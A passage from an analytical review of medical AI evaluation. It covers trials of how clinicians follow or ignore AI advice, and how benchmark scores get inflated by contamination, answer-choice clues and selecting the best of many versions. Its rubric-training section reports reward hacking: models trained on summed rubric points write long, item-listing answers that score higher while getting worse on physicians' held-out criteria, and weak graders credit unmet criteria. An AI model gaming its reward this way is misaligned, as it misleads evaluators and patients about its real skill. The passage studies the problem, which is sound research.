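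The trial mostly shows what people do when they are given a clue to a question that is beyond them. A junior doctor at night can be in that situation, but the trial is weak evidence about a clinician who has her own view. Strangely, the misleading explanations influenced students a great deal and the correct ones hardly at all. The two kinds may have differed in more than correctness, for example in how plainly they pointed to one option. In their editorial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that learners may gain only shallow knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers. They also describe the setting as artificial test-taking.

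In a pilot by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 recommendations drafted with GPT-4, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. Overall, they judged correctly 66% of the time, whereas rejecting every recommendation would have been correct 52% of the time.

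This result is worrying because participants could have learned from feedback that the AI was wrong about half the time. After every decision, the screen showed whether the recommendation had been correct, and they gained or lost ten points. They also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but did not act on those doubts. Choudhury and colleagues sensibly conclude that lower survey ratings of trust in bad advice do not mean that people will reject it.

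The pilot has many weaknesses. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences. Diagnosing from a short text is not most nurses' job, and the study was not meant to test whether they could do it unaided. The researchers counted fifty missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate for wrong advice may be slightly above 50%.

In the September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, junior clinicians caught 15.8% of GPT-4o's hallucinations. The study measured detection rather than acceptance. A clinician can overlook a false sentence about an old operation and still treat the patient correctly, so missing 84% of hallucinations does not mean making 84% of the possible mistakes. But if the juniors had missed only trivial errors, they should have caught more when the stakes were higher, and Ashoo reports that they didn't. A detection rate also needs a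 false-alarm rate beside it, because someone who flags every sentence will catch every hallucination without distinguishing true sentences from false ones.

### Physicians who trusted a label over their own results

All of these experiments show the clinician one piece of advice about one case. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong if they could watch the outcomes accumulate. Its two online experiments included 223 people in total who said they were physicians.

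Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 participants, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

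| | Drug works equally well for all | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and then believed their experience had confirmed them. Following the labels partly explains this belief. Because 89% of "high sensitivity" patients received the drug, a typical participant saw only about three of them go untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without it. The ratings for that group are also suspiciously close to 70 in both experiments, the recovery rate among treated patients. Many participants may have reported how often treated patients recovered without subtracting how often untreated patients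 did.

That mistake has little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run the same task with members of the public, without saying that an AI had produced the labels, and found the same pattern. In the first of the new experiments, neither participants' attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability detectably affected how often they gave the drug. They may have deferred to the AI no more than they would have to a guideline or a laboratory report.

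Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to the label may have been reasonable. Because the disease was invented, the physicians had no knowledge of it to check the label against, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the treatment decisions, at least early on, but it justifies less well the physicians' rating of a useless drug at 67.6 after watching 60 patients.

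### Doctors who ignored good advice

Dermatologists did close to the opposite in an experiment that Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) describe in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In mid-2023, 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through a German professional association, rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. They first rated each image on their own, then saw the AI's rating and could change theirs. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

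Dermatologists whose first answer was right kept it in 85.6% of cases where the AI was wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 10.0% of cases. They lost 82 right answers by following wrong advice and missed 1,245 chances to correct themselves. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but would have been 79% if they had copied the AI every time.

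The scoring probably exaggerates how much the dermatologists resisted the AI's advice. Küper and colleagues counted any rating between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion was still marked wrong. They also chose the AI's five errors without considering how hard the images were. Even so, no plausible change to the cut-offs would make the 1,245 missed corrections evidence of over-reliance.

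The comparison below covers three experiments that measured both mistakes.

| Experiment | Advice that was wrong | Followed wrong advice | Did not benefit from right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, students | All in one group, none in another | 64% of answers | 77% of answers still wrong |
| Choudhury and colleagues, mostly nurses | 11 of 21 | 50% accepted | 16.5% rejected |
| Küper and colleagues, dermatologists | 5 of 24 | 14.4% of right answers abandoned | 90.0% of wrong answers kept |

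The percentages have different denominators, so they allow only a rough comparison. Expertise is one likely reason for the differences, since dermatologists examine lesions routinely, whereas the students were close to guessing. Within Küper's sample, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, though the effect was small. The dermatologists had also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have contributed to the differences. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

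The best-known evidence of under-reliance on a language model comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial run in late 2023 that planted no errors in the model's answers. It gave 50 US physicians an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and half had conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

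The trial can't establish whether the physicians saw good answers and ignored them. The model's 92% score came from a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds and that included the whole vignette. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 16 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had never used such a model or used one less than monthly, so they may have got worse answers. Goh and colleagues suggest better prompting as a remedy. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it gave points for every relevant finding listed for or against a diagnosis, and a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out findings that a program can list in seconds.

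The later Pakistani trial without planted errors had a much more favourable result, with the LLM raising physicians' scores by 27.5 points after adjustment. Unlike the physicians in Goh's American trial, these physicians had been specifically trained to use an LLM, but they also had much more room to improve, scoring 42.6% without the model compared with 74% in Goh's trial. The LLM alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Sánchez's conclusion that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning is based only on Goh's trial, because his review excluded preprints.

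### What a trial with half its advice wrong can measure

Researchers plant so many errors because a small trial would otherwise have too few to study well. In Qazi's trial, the 22 physicians given flawed advice saw up to 132 vignettes between them, 66 of them with an error. If the advice had been wrong one time in twenty, only six or seven vignettes in the whole trial would have had an error.

A drawback of planting errors is that the headline result depends on the error rate the researchers chose. If the physicians had fallen for errors at the same rate but met them in 5% of vignettes instead of 50%, the average loss would have been about 1.4 points, not 14. A planted-error trial estimates how much damage a wrong answer does once a clinician sees it. The tool's net effect also depends on how often it is wrong in use and how much its right answers help, as in the break-even formula. A trial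 can't measure how much right answers help unless it includes a group working without AI.

Simply scaling the result down isn't safe either. Clinicians may be less vigilant with a tool that is rarely wrong. On the other hand, planted errors fall on cases that the physicians could mostly have solved, while a model's own errors fall more often on hard cases. In Qazi's trial, the group with sound advice got the top diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, so accuracy had a lot of room to fall.

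The net effect looks quite different in a study that didn't add errors to the AI's output. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports how inexperienced residents read children's X-rays before and after seeing the output of an image-recognition system. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. Their accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%, and the average number of fractures they missed fell from 129 to 100. Over-reliance harmed some diagnoses, but the tool helped nearly three times as often. The same residents might have seemed very gullible in a trial that planted errors in half of the images. The study had only three readers, and the system was not an LLM, so the ratio may not carry over to chatbots.

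### What vignettes leave out

Planting errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, so these trials have to use invented or old cases. A vignette gives the clinician, and often the AI, all the relevant facts in one paragraph. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on LLM support comes from static text like this. In that paper's simulated consultations, the AI made suggestions by voice while the physician was still gathering information. A wrong suggestion at that stage could change which questions the physician asks, so that the facts that would have exposed the error never come up. Vignettes can't reproduce this effect because they provide those facts from the start.

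Vignettes also remove protections that doctors have with real patients, whom they can examine, test, discuss with a colleague or see again the next week. Participants in an experiment may be less careful because they know no one will be hurt, or more careful because someone is grading them.

Qazi's physicians also had more time than some specialists have in practice, an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in two Chinese hospitals where an ordinary specialist consultation lasted 4.4 minutes.

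That trial is the best evidence so far that physicians seeing real patients do not simply copy an AI. It randomly assigned 2,069 patients, 131 of them in paediatrics, to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot based on a GPT-4 model. The chatbot took a history and wrote a referral report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own.

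Tao and colleagues then used a statistical classifier to predict from each physician's note alone whether the physician had received a chatbot report. Its predictions were little better than chance. They also found no significant differences between notes written with and without a report in any of five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment. They call these results compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the AI's content.

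"Compelling" is too strong. The analysis would probably have revealed specialists pasting reports into their notes, so it is useful to know that it did not. But it compares the notes as a whole, so it would not detect a specialist who accepted one wrong diagnosis in a hundred. Copying is also hard to detect when the physician would have written much the same thing as the AI. The reports matched the physicians' diagnoses in 66.7% of cases and contradicted them in no more than 5.7%, and in the rest the physician's note was blank. Since the specialists read the reports before seeing the patients, that agreement could mean that the chatbot was right, that the specialists followed it, or some of both.

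Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features. Distinguishing good use from over-reliance would have required an independent judgement of which suggestions were wrong and a count of how many of those the specialists accepted.

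## How a model can gain benchmark points without gaining clinical skill

The experiments on clinicians fixed the share of wrong advice in advance. A hospital choosing a real tool has to estimate that share, usually from a benchmark score. Scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with patient care. The model may have seen the questions in training, or the answer choices may contain clues to the correct one. The developer may have tested many versions and reported the one that scored highest by chance, or trained the model on the kind of scoring rule that the test uses.

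### Memorised questions

Most medical benchmarks are public, so their questions can easily end up in training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a general benchmark that includes some medical subjects, and found much of the wording together with the correct answer for 13.8% of them. The share was higher in anatomy (five of nine) and medical genetics (three of nine), but these samples are tiny. Finding a question online also doesn't prove that a model has learned it.

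In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal gave fourteen models 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks. They then repeated 2,576 of the questions in two other forms, one without the answer choices and one with only the choices, from which the model had to work out the hidden question. They left out the other 500 because their only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe". The averages below are for the 2,576 repeated questions and the twelve models in the main comparison.

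If a model can reconstruct a question from its answer choices, the question may have been in its training data. The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reconstructed about one question in four, while Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed one in eleven. But the choices alone can also reveal what a question is about. Anyone who knows some paediatrics and reads "reflux, pyloric stenosis, twisted bowel, cow's milk allergy" will guess that the question is about a vomiting baby.

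Further checks suggest that the models mostly guessed in this way. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another AI model review 120 of the successful reconstructions twice. Both times, it judged that 107 could have come from the answer choices and textbook knowledge, and it found no distinctive detail of the original question in any of the 120. The researchers also showed models the first half of a question and asked for the rest. Even when the prompt named the benchmark, only 10 of 2,160 attempts came close to the original wording. These checks would miss a model that had learned which answer goes with a case without storing the text.

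Accuracy also stayed high on the questions that models could not rebuild, averaging 81.0%, compared with 88.4% on the ones they could. The average for all the questions was 82.3%, so leaving out the rebuilt questions would lower it by only 1.3 points. Even that difference may not come from memory, since easy questions are probably easier both to rebuild and to answer. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the link between rebuilding it and answering it correctly disappeared.

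Another way to look for memorisation is to test models on cases newer than their training data. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,756 cases from four online medical communities, all posted since January 2023 and answered by at least one verified physician. An AI pipeline turned the physicians' advice into criteria, about six per case, and GPT-4.1 graded the models' free-text answers against them. Of 38 models, 32 (84%) scored lower on cases posted after their training cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99 points. Since the full set includes the newer cases, comparing older and newer cases directly would show somewhat larger gaps.

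Yan and colleagues say this confirms "pervasive data contamination risks", but contamination is only one possible cause. Another is that a model can't know about guidance that appeared after its training ended. To test this second explanation, they gave six models the January 2026 cases, with and without the ability to search medical sources.

| Score (%) | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with search |
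|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

Search recovered the whole drop for Qwen3-14B but only about a seventh of it for GPT-5.2, which suggests that missing knowledge explains part of the drop. However, the researchers did not test search on the older cases, where it might have helped just as much. Their review of the models' worst answers also fits poorly with this explanation, since it attributed few of the leading models' failures to gaps in knowledge. Those models much more often ignored the patient's particular circumstances.

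The new cases may also have been harder. Scores varied widely between specialties, and Yan and colleagues did not match old and new cases for specialty, language or website. Harder cases would lower nearly every model's score, so the 32 falling scores are not independent pieces of evidence. A better test would use cases from a single period that came before some models' cutoffs and after others'. If only the models with earlier cutoffs did worse than expected, the difficulty of the cases could not be the reason. Contamination probably raises some medical scores, but neither study suggests that it accounts for most of what a strong model can do.

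### Clues in the answer choices

Removing the answer choices made a much bigger difference. In *From Small to Large*, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 23.9 points, the smallest drop of any model.

Lucky guesses account for little of this. A model that knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 82.3%, so losing the chance to guess should lower its score by only about six points. Answer choices also help in other ways. A model can use the fact that the boy's vomit is "never green" as evidence against a listed twisted bowel, and it may recognise pyloric stenosis on the list when it would not have thought of it otherwise.

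But the questions themselves explain part of the 31-point drop. Exam writers assume that the reader can see the options, and some questions make no sense without them. One from an Indian entrance exam asks only for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Grading also matters, because another AI model decided whether each free-text answer matched the key. An independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked, but that expert was a veterinarian, not a physician. The study also did not measure how doctors would do without the options. They would surely lose points too, so the drop overstates how much the models in particular depend on the options.

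The two largest drops, 40.0 and 37.6 points, were in Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only medically specialised models in the study. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical tuning makes a model rely more on the answer choices. But the MedGemma models also seem to have written very little reasoning when the choices were removed. The study's cost records show that they used roughly 200 tokens (word fragments) per question, including the question itself, while every other model used about 400 or more. The third-largest drop, 36.8 points, was in Qwen 3.5 9B, which had used a reasoning mode in the multiple-choice test and wrote far less without the choices. The differences between models may therefore reflect how long they reasoned as much as whether they were medically tuned.

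In 2025, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". On the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer, six models' scores fell by between about 9 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 38 points (Llama 3.3 70B). A model that works out the diagnosis first should choose the new option because its diagnosis isn't listed, whereas one that looks for the best match will pick a wrong option. The sample was small, and people probably find "none of the others" awkward too, but the wide spread suggests that models can reach similar exam scores in quite different ways.

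Questions with images can have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu and colleagues, September 2025) stress-tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks, including ones that combine text with images. The models often answered correctly without the images, and trivial changes to the prompt could change their answers. A question that a model can answer without the X-ray can't measure how well the model reads X-rays, even though guessing a finding from the patient's history is legitimate and radiologists use the history too.

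### Choosing the best of many versions

Luck can also inflate scores, even if no question has leaked and every question is sound. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, with different prompts or from different points in training, and each would answer 90% of all possible exam questions correctly. On any one test, some will score above 90% and some below. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) for a test with n questions. That is 0.84 percentage points for the MedQA test set, which has 1,273 questions, and 2.1 for a test with 200.

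If the developer reports only the top score, that score will be too high. On average, the highest of 20 independent results is about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. That adds 1.6 points on the longer test and 4.0 on the shorter one.

| Equally good versions tried | Expected gain, 1,273 questions | Expected gain, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

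These figures are upper limits, because versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to 0.8 and 2.0 points for 20 versions. Whatever its size, the gain would disappear on new questions, where the chosen version would be expected to score 90%, like the rest.

A gain of about one point matters because the top models' scores are so close. *From Small to Large* reports scores between 93.95% and 94.66% for the four best models on MedQA. At that level, picking the best of 20 independent versions would add about 1.2 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place.

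Errors in the answer keys make small differences even harder to interpret. All twelve models missed the same 107 questions across the four benchmarks, including 12 in MedQA. An AI reviewer judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. A model that scores 100% on the same MedQA questions, as OpenEvidence's reportedly did in September 2026, has to match the key on those 12, including any answers that are wrong.

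Developers rarely publish the versions they rejected, but repeated attempts sometimes appear on public leaderboards. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* lists three versions of a system called MDIA, all from May 2026, which scored 57.75, 61.66 and 62.72 on the same 525 cases. The version numbers run from 1.0.41 to 1.0.53, so there may have been others in between. A rise of five points is probably too large to be due to luck alone. The system may have improved, but a developer who can read the cases and scoring criteria after each attempt can also fix the specific faults that lose points on this test.

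Large companies also use benchmark scores to guide development. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which the company created, as measures of its progress in health. This is a reasonable use of a benchmark, but a team that chooses between designs by their HealthBench scores is also picking the best of several versions.

### Training towards the scoring rule

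HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known rubric-graded benchmark in medicine. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations across 26 specialties and about 48,000 scoring criteria, which 262 doctors helped write. GPT-4.1 grades the responses. OpenAI found that its grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

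Developers can also use a rubric to train a model. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a second model checks each one against the criteria. A program computes a reward, usually the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above their group's average. Rubrics appeal to developers because a question like "what should I do next?" has no single correct answer that a program could check.

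The weakness comes from adding up the points. Under the invented rubric for the vomiting boy, a short answer that names pyloric stenosis and recommends the scan scores 9 of 18 points. A three-page answer that never mentions pyloric stenosis scores 13, or 72%, if it somewhere includes the scan (four points), the blood salts (six) and the warning about green vomit (three). Training would favour the long answer, although the short one is probably more useful to the boy's doctor.

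*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents a model gaining benchmark points without gaining clinical skill. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with rubrics and rewarded the sum of the points. They then tested it on HealthBench, using both the ordinary score and a score based only on the benchmark's physician-consensus criteria, which they had kept out of training. Those criteria assess whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular person.

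| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench score | Physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |

The ordinary score rose by more than five points, while the score on the held-out criteria fell by more than half. After training, the model's answers were four times as long. When given the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. Two other AI models compared the original and trained models' answers without seeing any rubric. One preferred the original model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in more than nine-tenths.

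The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower it.

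Shorter answers did almost as badly on the physicians' criteria, so length alone was not the cause. The model recovered about a third of its loss when the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. In the boy's case, a group containing the diagnosis, the scan and the blood salts would leave the rambling answer with only three points. But the short, correct answer would get none until it mentioned the salts, so all-or-nothing scoring has drawbacks too.

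The grader can also be a weak point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They regularly identified the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, and asked three leading models whether Qwen really met them. With the weak grader, all three models rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made similar mistakes, most commonly giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement, such as accepting "check the blood salts" when the criterion also requires correcting them before surgery.

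A developer who tracked only the training reward could miss the problem. The reward for the model trained with the weak grader kept rising throughout training, but its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench to the end, but AI judges comparing its answers with the original model's without a rubric preferred the original's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

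Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to rubrics that omit important faults, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to adding up the points. Both explanations can be true, because a rubric with no penalty for burying the diagnosis rewards long lists, and adding up the points lets those lists make up for a missing diagnosis. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) similarly reports that a medical model trained to cover as many criteria as possible won only 10.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. Also rewarding precision raised this to 68.0% and halved the length of the answers, which still covered nearly as many criteria, so training on rubrics doesn't have to make answers worse.

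All three studies used medical rubrics from the same software-generated collection, RubricHub, so they are less independent than they look. AI models also did nearly all of the judging, and doctors might judge the long answers more or less harshly. Still, scores fell on criteria that practising doctors had written, which is hard to dismiss as grader bias.

Whether the best-known models have suffered in the same way is less clear. In OpenAI's figures for its own models from 2024 and 2025, the HealthBench score rose from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 59.8 for o3, while the score on the physician-consensus criteria rose from 88.7 to 92.8. The second rise is smaller in points, but each closed roughly two-fifths of the gap to 100. The small Qwen model's two scores, by contrast, moved in opposite directions.

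Other developers have trained models directly on HealthBench. For example, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of the 5,000 cases for training and kept the other 1,000 for testing. This split keeps the model from memorising the test cases. But all 5,000 cases came from the same project and have the same style of criteria, so a model can learn what HealthBench tends to reward and apply it to the test cases. Its score is then not comparable with that of a model that has never trained on HealthBench.

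### HealthBench Professional and its ranking

In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder benchmark for questions that clinicians ask. Its 525 tasks cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also gave the hardest conversations 3.5 times their natural share, according to The Decoder. A model that scores 60 would therefore probably do better on the ordinary questions it gets in everyday use.

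At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's clinician product and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. Doctors who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. That score is the percentage of available points they earned, not the percentage of answers they got right, and a busy doctor may well leave out details that earn points under a rubric but that a colleague would take for granted.

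The 11-point gap between GPT-5.4 alone and the same model in the clinician product may come partly from the search function and partly from instructions that produce the kind of answer the rubric favours. The Decoder says it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark, and notes that OpenAI ranked its own models on its own test. OpenAI made the tasks public, which lets others check the scores but also makes it easier to train models on the tasks.

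Selecting hard cases could work against OpenAI, because if the doctors were probing OpenAI's models, the benchmark will contain more of those models' mistakes than of their rivals'. The choice of criteria could work in its favour, since a company presumably trains its models to give the kind of answer it considers good. Results elsewhere fit this second possibility. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, was only middling on the multiple-choice questions in *From Small to Large*. On LiveMedBench, which uses much of HealthBench's approach and also has GPT-4.1 as its grader, it scored 25.0%, compared with 18.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. It may really be better at open questions, or OpenAI's models may be better adapted to this style of grading.

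Developers now often report a length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional, which takes points off for long answers. Vellum, an AI software company, lists these adjusted scores in its review of the GPT-6 Astra launch:

| Model | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra may be out of date. OpenAI revised its HealthBench results on 22 September 2026 because of a configuration error, according to the model's system card, which is its safety and testing report. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0 instead of 60.9, perhaps because it uses the score before adjustment for length. This five-point difference is larger than the gap between first and third place in the table. With 525 tasks scored from 0 to 1, the standard error of each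 score could also be as high as 2.1 points, so the order of the top three is far from certain.

A length penalty removes one easy way to gain points, but the Qwen experiment suggests it won't remove the underlying incentive, because a model can still name many items briefly. Shortening the Qwen model's answers by 42% recovered only about one of the 28 points it had lost on the physicians' criteria.

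### Medically tuned models and their base models

Developers often take a general model and train it further on medical texts or exam questions. The resulting model usually scores well on medical benchmarks, but the original model often did too. *Applying Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Aerts, 2026) describes how Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models with their general counterparts and found that the medical versions did not consistently do better. Jeong objected that developers tend to compare a medical model with other medical models or with well-known general ones, and often leave out the base model.

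*From Small to Large* did not test the general model that MedGemma 27B was built from, so the results don't show whether the medical training helped. MedGemma scored 92.0% on MedQA and beat two much larger general models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, across the multiple-choice questions. Without the choices, it fell behind both, though this may be partly because its answers were short.

Yan and colleagues also found that general models did better than medical ones on LiveMedBench. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, compared with 25.6% for Baichuan M3, the best of the medical models. This is weak evidence about the value of medical tuning, because the general models at the top are probably far larger. Differences in size can hide a benefit from tuning. MedGemma 27B scored only 5.9%, but that was close to the 6.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose commercial model.

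*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the comparison Jeong asked for, between each trained model and its untrained version. In the table, "grouped rubrics" means the researchers' full method, which also rewrites each group of criteria and adds a condition that cancels that group's points.

| Change from the base model, in points | HealthBench | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on example answers | +9.1 | −5.7 |
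| Qwen3-4B, trained on summed rubric points | +5.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on grouped rubrics | +8.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on example answers | +9.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on summed rubric points | +5.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on grouped rubrics | +8.6 | +0.8 |

Every kind of training raised the HealthBench score by at least five points, but none raised the MedQA score by as much as one point. The models apparently learned to give answers that better fit a rubric, without learning more of the medicine that the exam tests. Some of that change may still be useful. The 4B model trained on example answers scored 66.3 on the physicians' held-out criteria, up from 54.1 before training, even though it had the largest loss on MedQA. A reader would need both its HealthBench and MedQA scores to see that training had improved the model in one way and made it worse in another.

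## How well benchmark scores predict performance in care

Suppose a hospital is sure that no MedQA questions leaked into a model's training data and that the developer did not pick a version that scored well by chance. A score of 94% would still only measure how well the model answers exam questions, and the hospital wants to know how it will do with patients.

### What a correlation of 0.59 means

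*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) compared 85 models' benchmark scores with 702 evaluations of those models on clinical tasks, drawn from 168 published studies. MedQA scores were the best predictor of performance on the clinical tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Scores on medical benchmarks correlated more closely with one another, at 0.79 on average.

A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kim and Yoon also report a Kendall's tau of 0.52. This similar measure is easier to interpret because it is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.52 means that the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected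 by chance.

A hospital choosing between two models with no other information should therefore pick the higher scorer. But many of those pairs compare a large commercial model with a small open one. When two models are a point apart on MedQA, as the leaders now are, the odds that the higher scorer does better in care must be closer to even. The correlation also doesn't measure how good any model is, since the benchmark and care rankings could match perfectly even if every model gave dangerous advice to half its patients.

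The link also varies a lot between tasks. The last column converts Kendall's tau in the same rough way as above.

| Clinical task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs in which the higher MedQA scorer did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
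| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

MedQA scores are a poor guide to how well a model pulls facts out of clinical text, and summarizing charts was the most common request to Stanford's ChatEHR.

Kim and Yoon call the clinical results "real-world" performance, but that overstates how closely the evaluations resembled patient care. Two-thirds of the evaluations used multiple-choice questions, and 39% took their questions from board exams or quizzes. Another 39% used vignettes, which included cases based on real patients' data, published case reports, and cases generated by a language model. Kim and Yoon don't report evaluations on real patients as a separate category, but there were probably few of them. A review of 761 studies, cited in the JMIR paper discussed below, reportedly found that only 5% used data from real patient care.

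The correlation falls as the tasks become less like exams. It was 0.76 for tasks taken from board exams, 0.54 for vignettes and 0.36 for the mixed group of remaining sources. For work with real patients, it could well be lower than 0.59.

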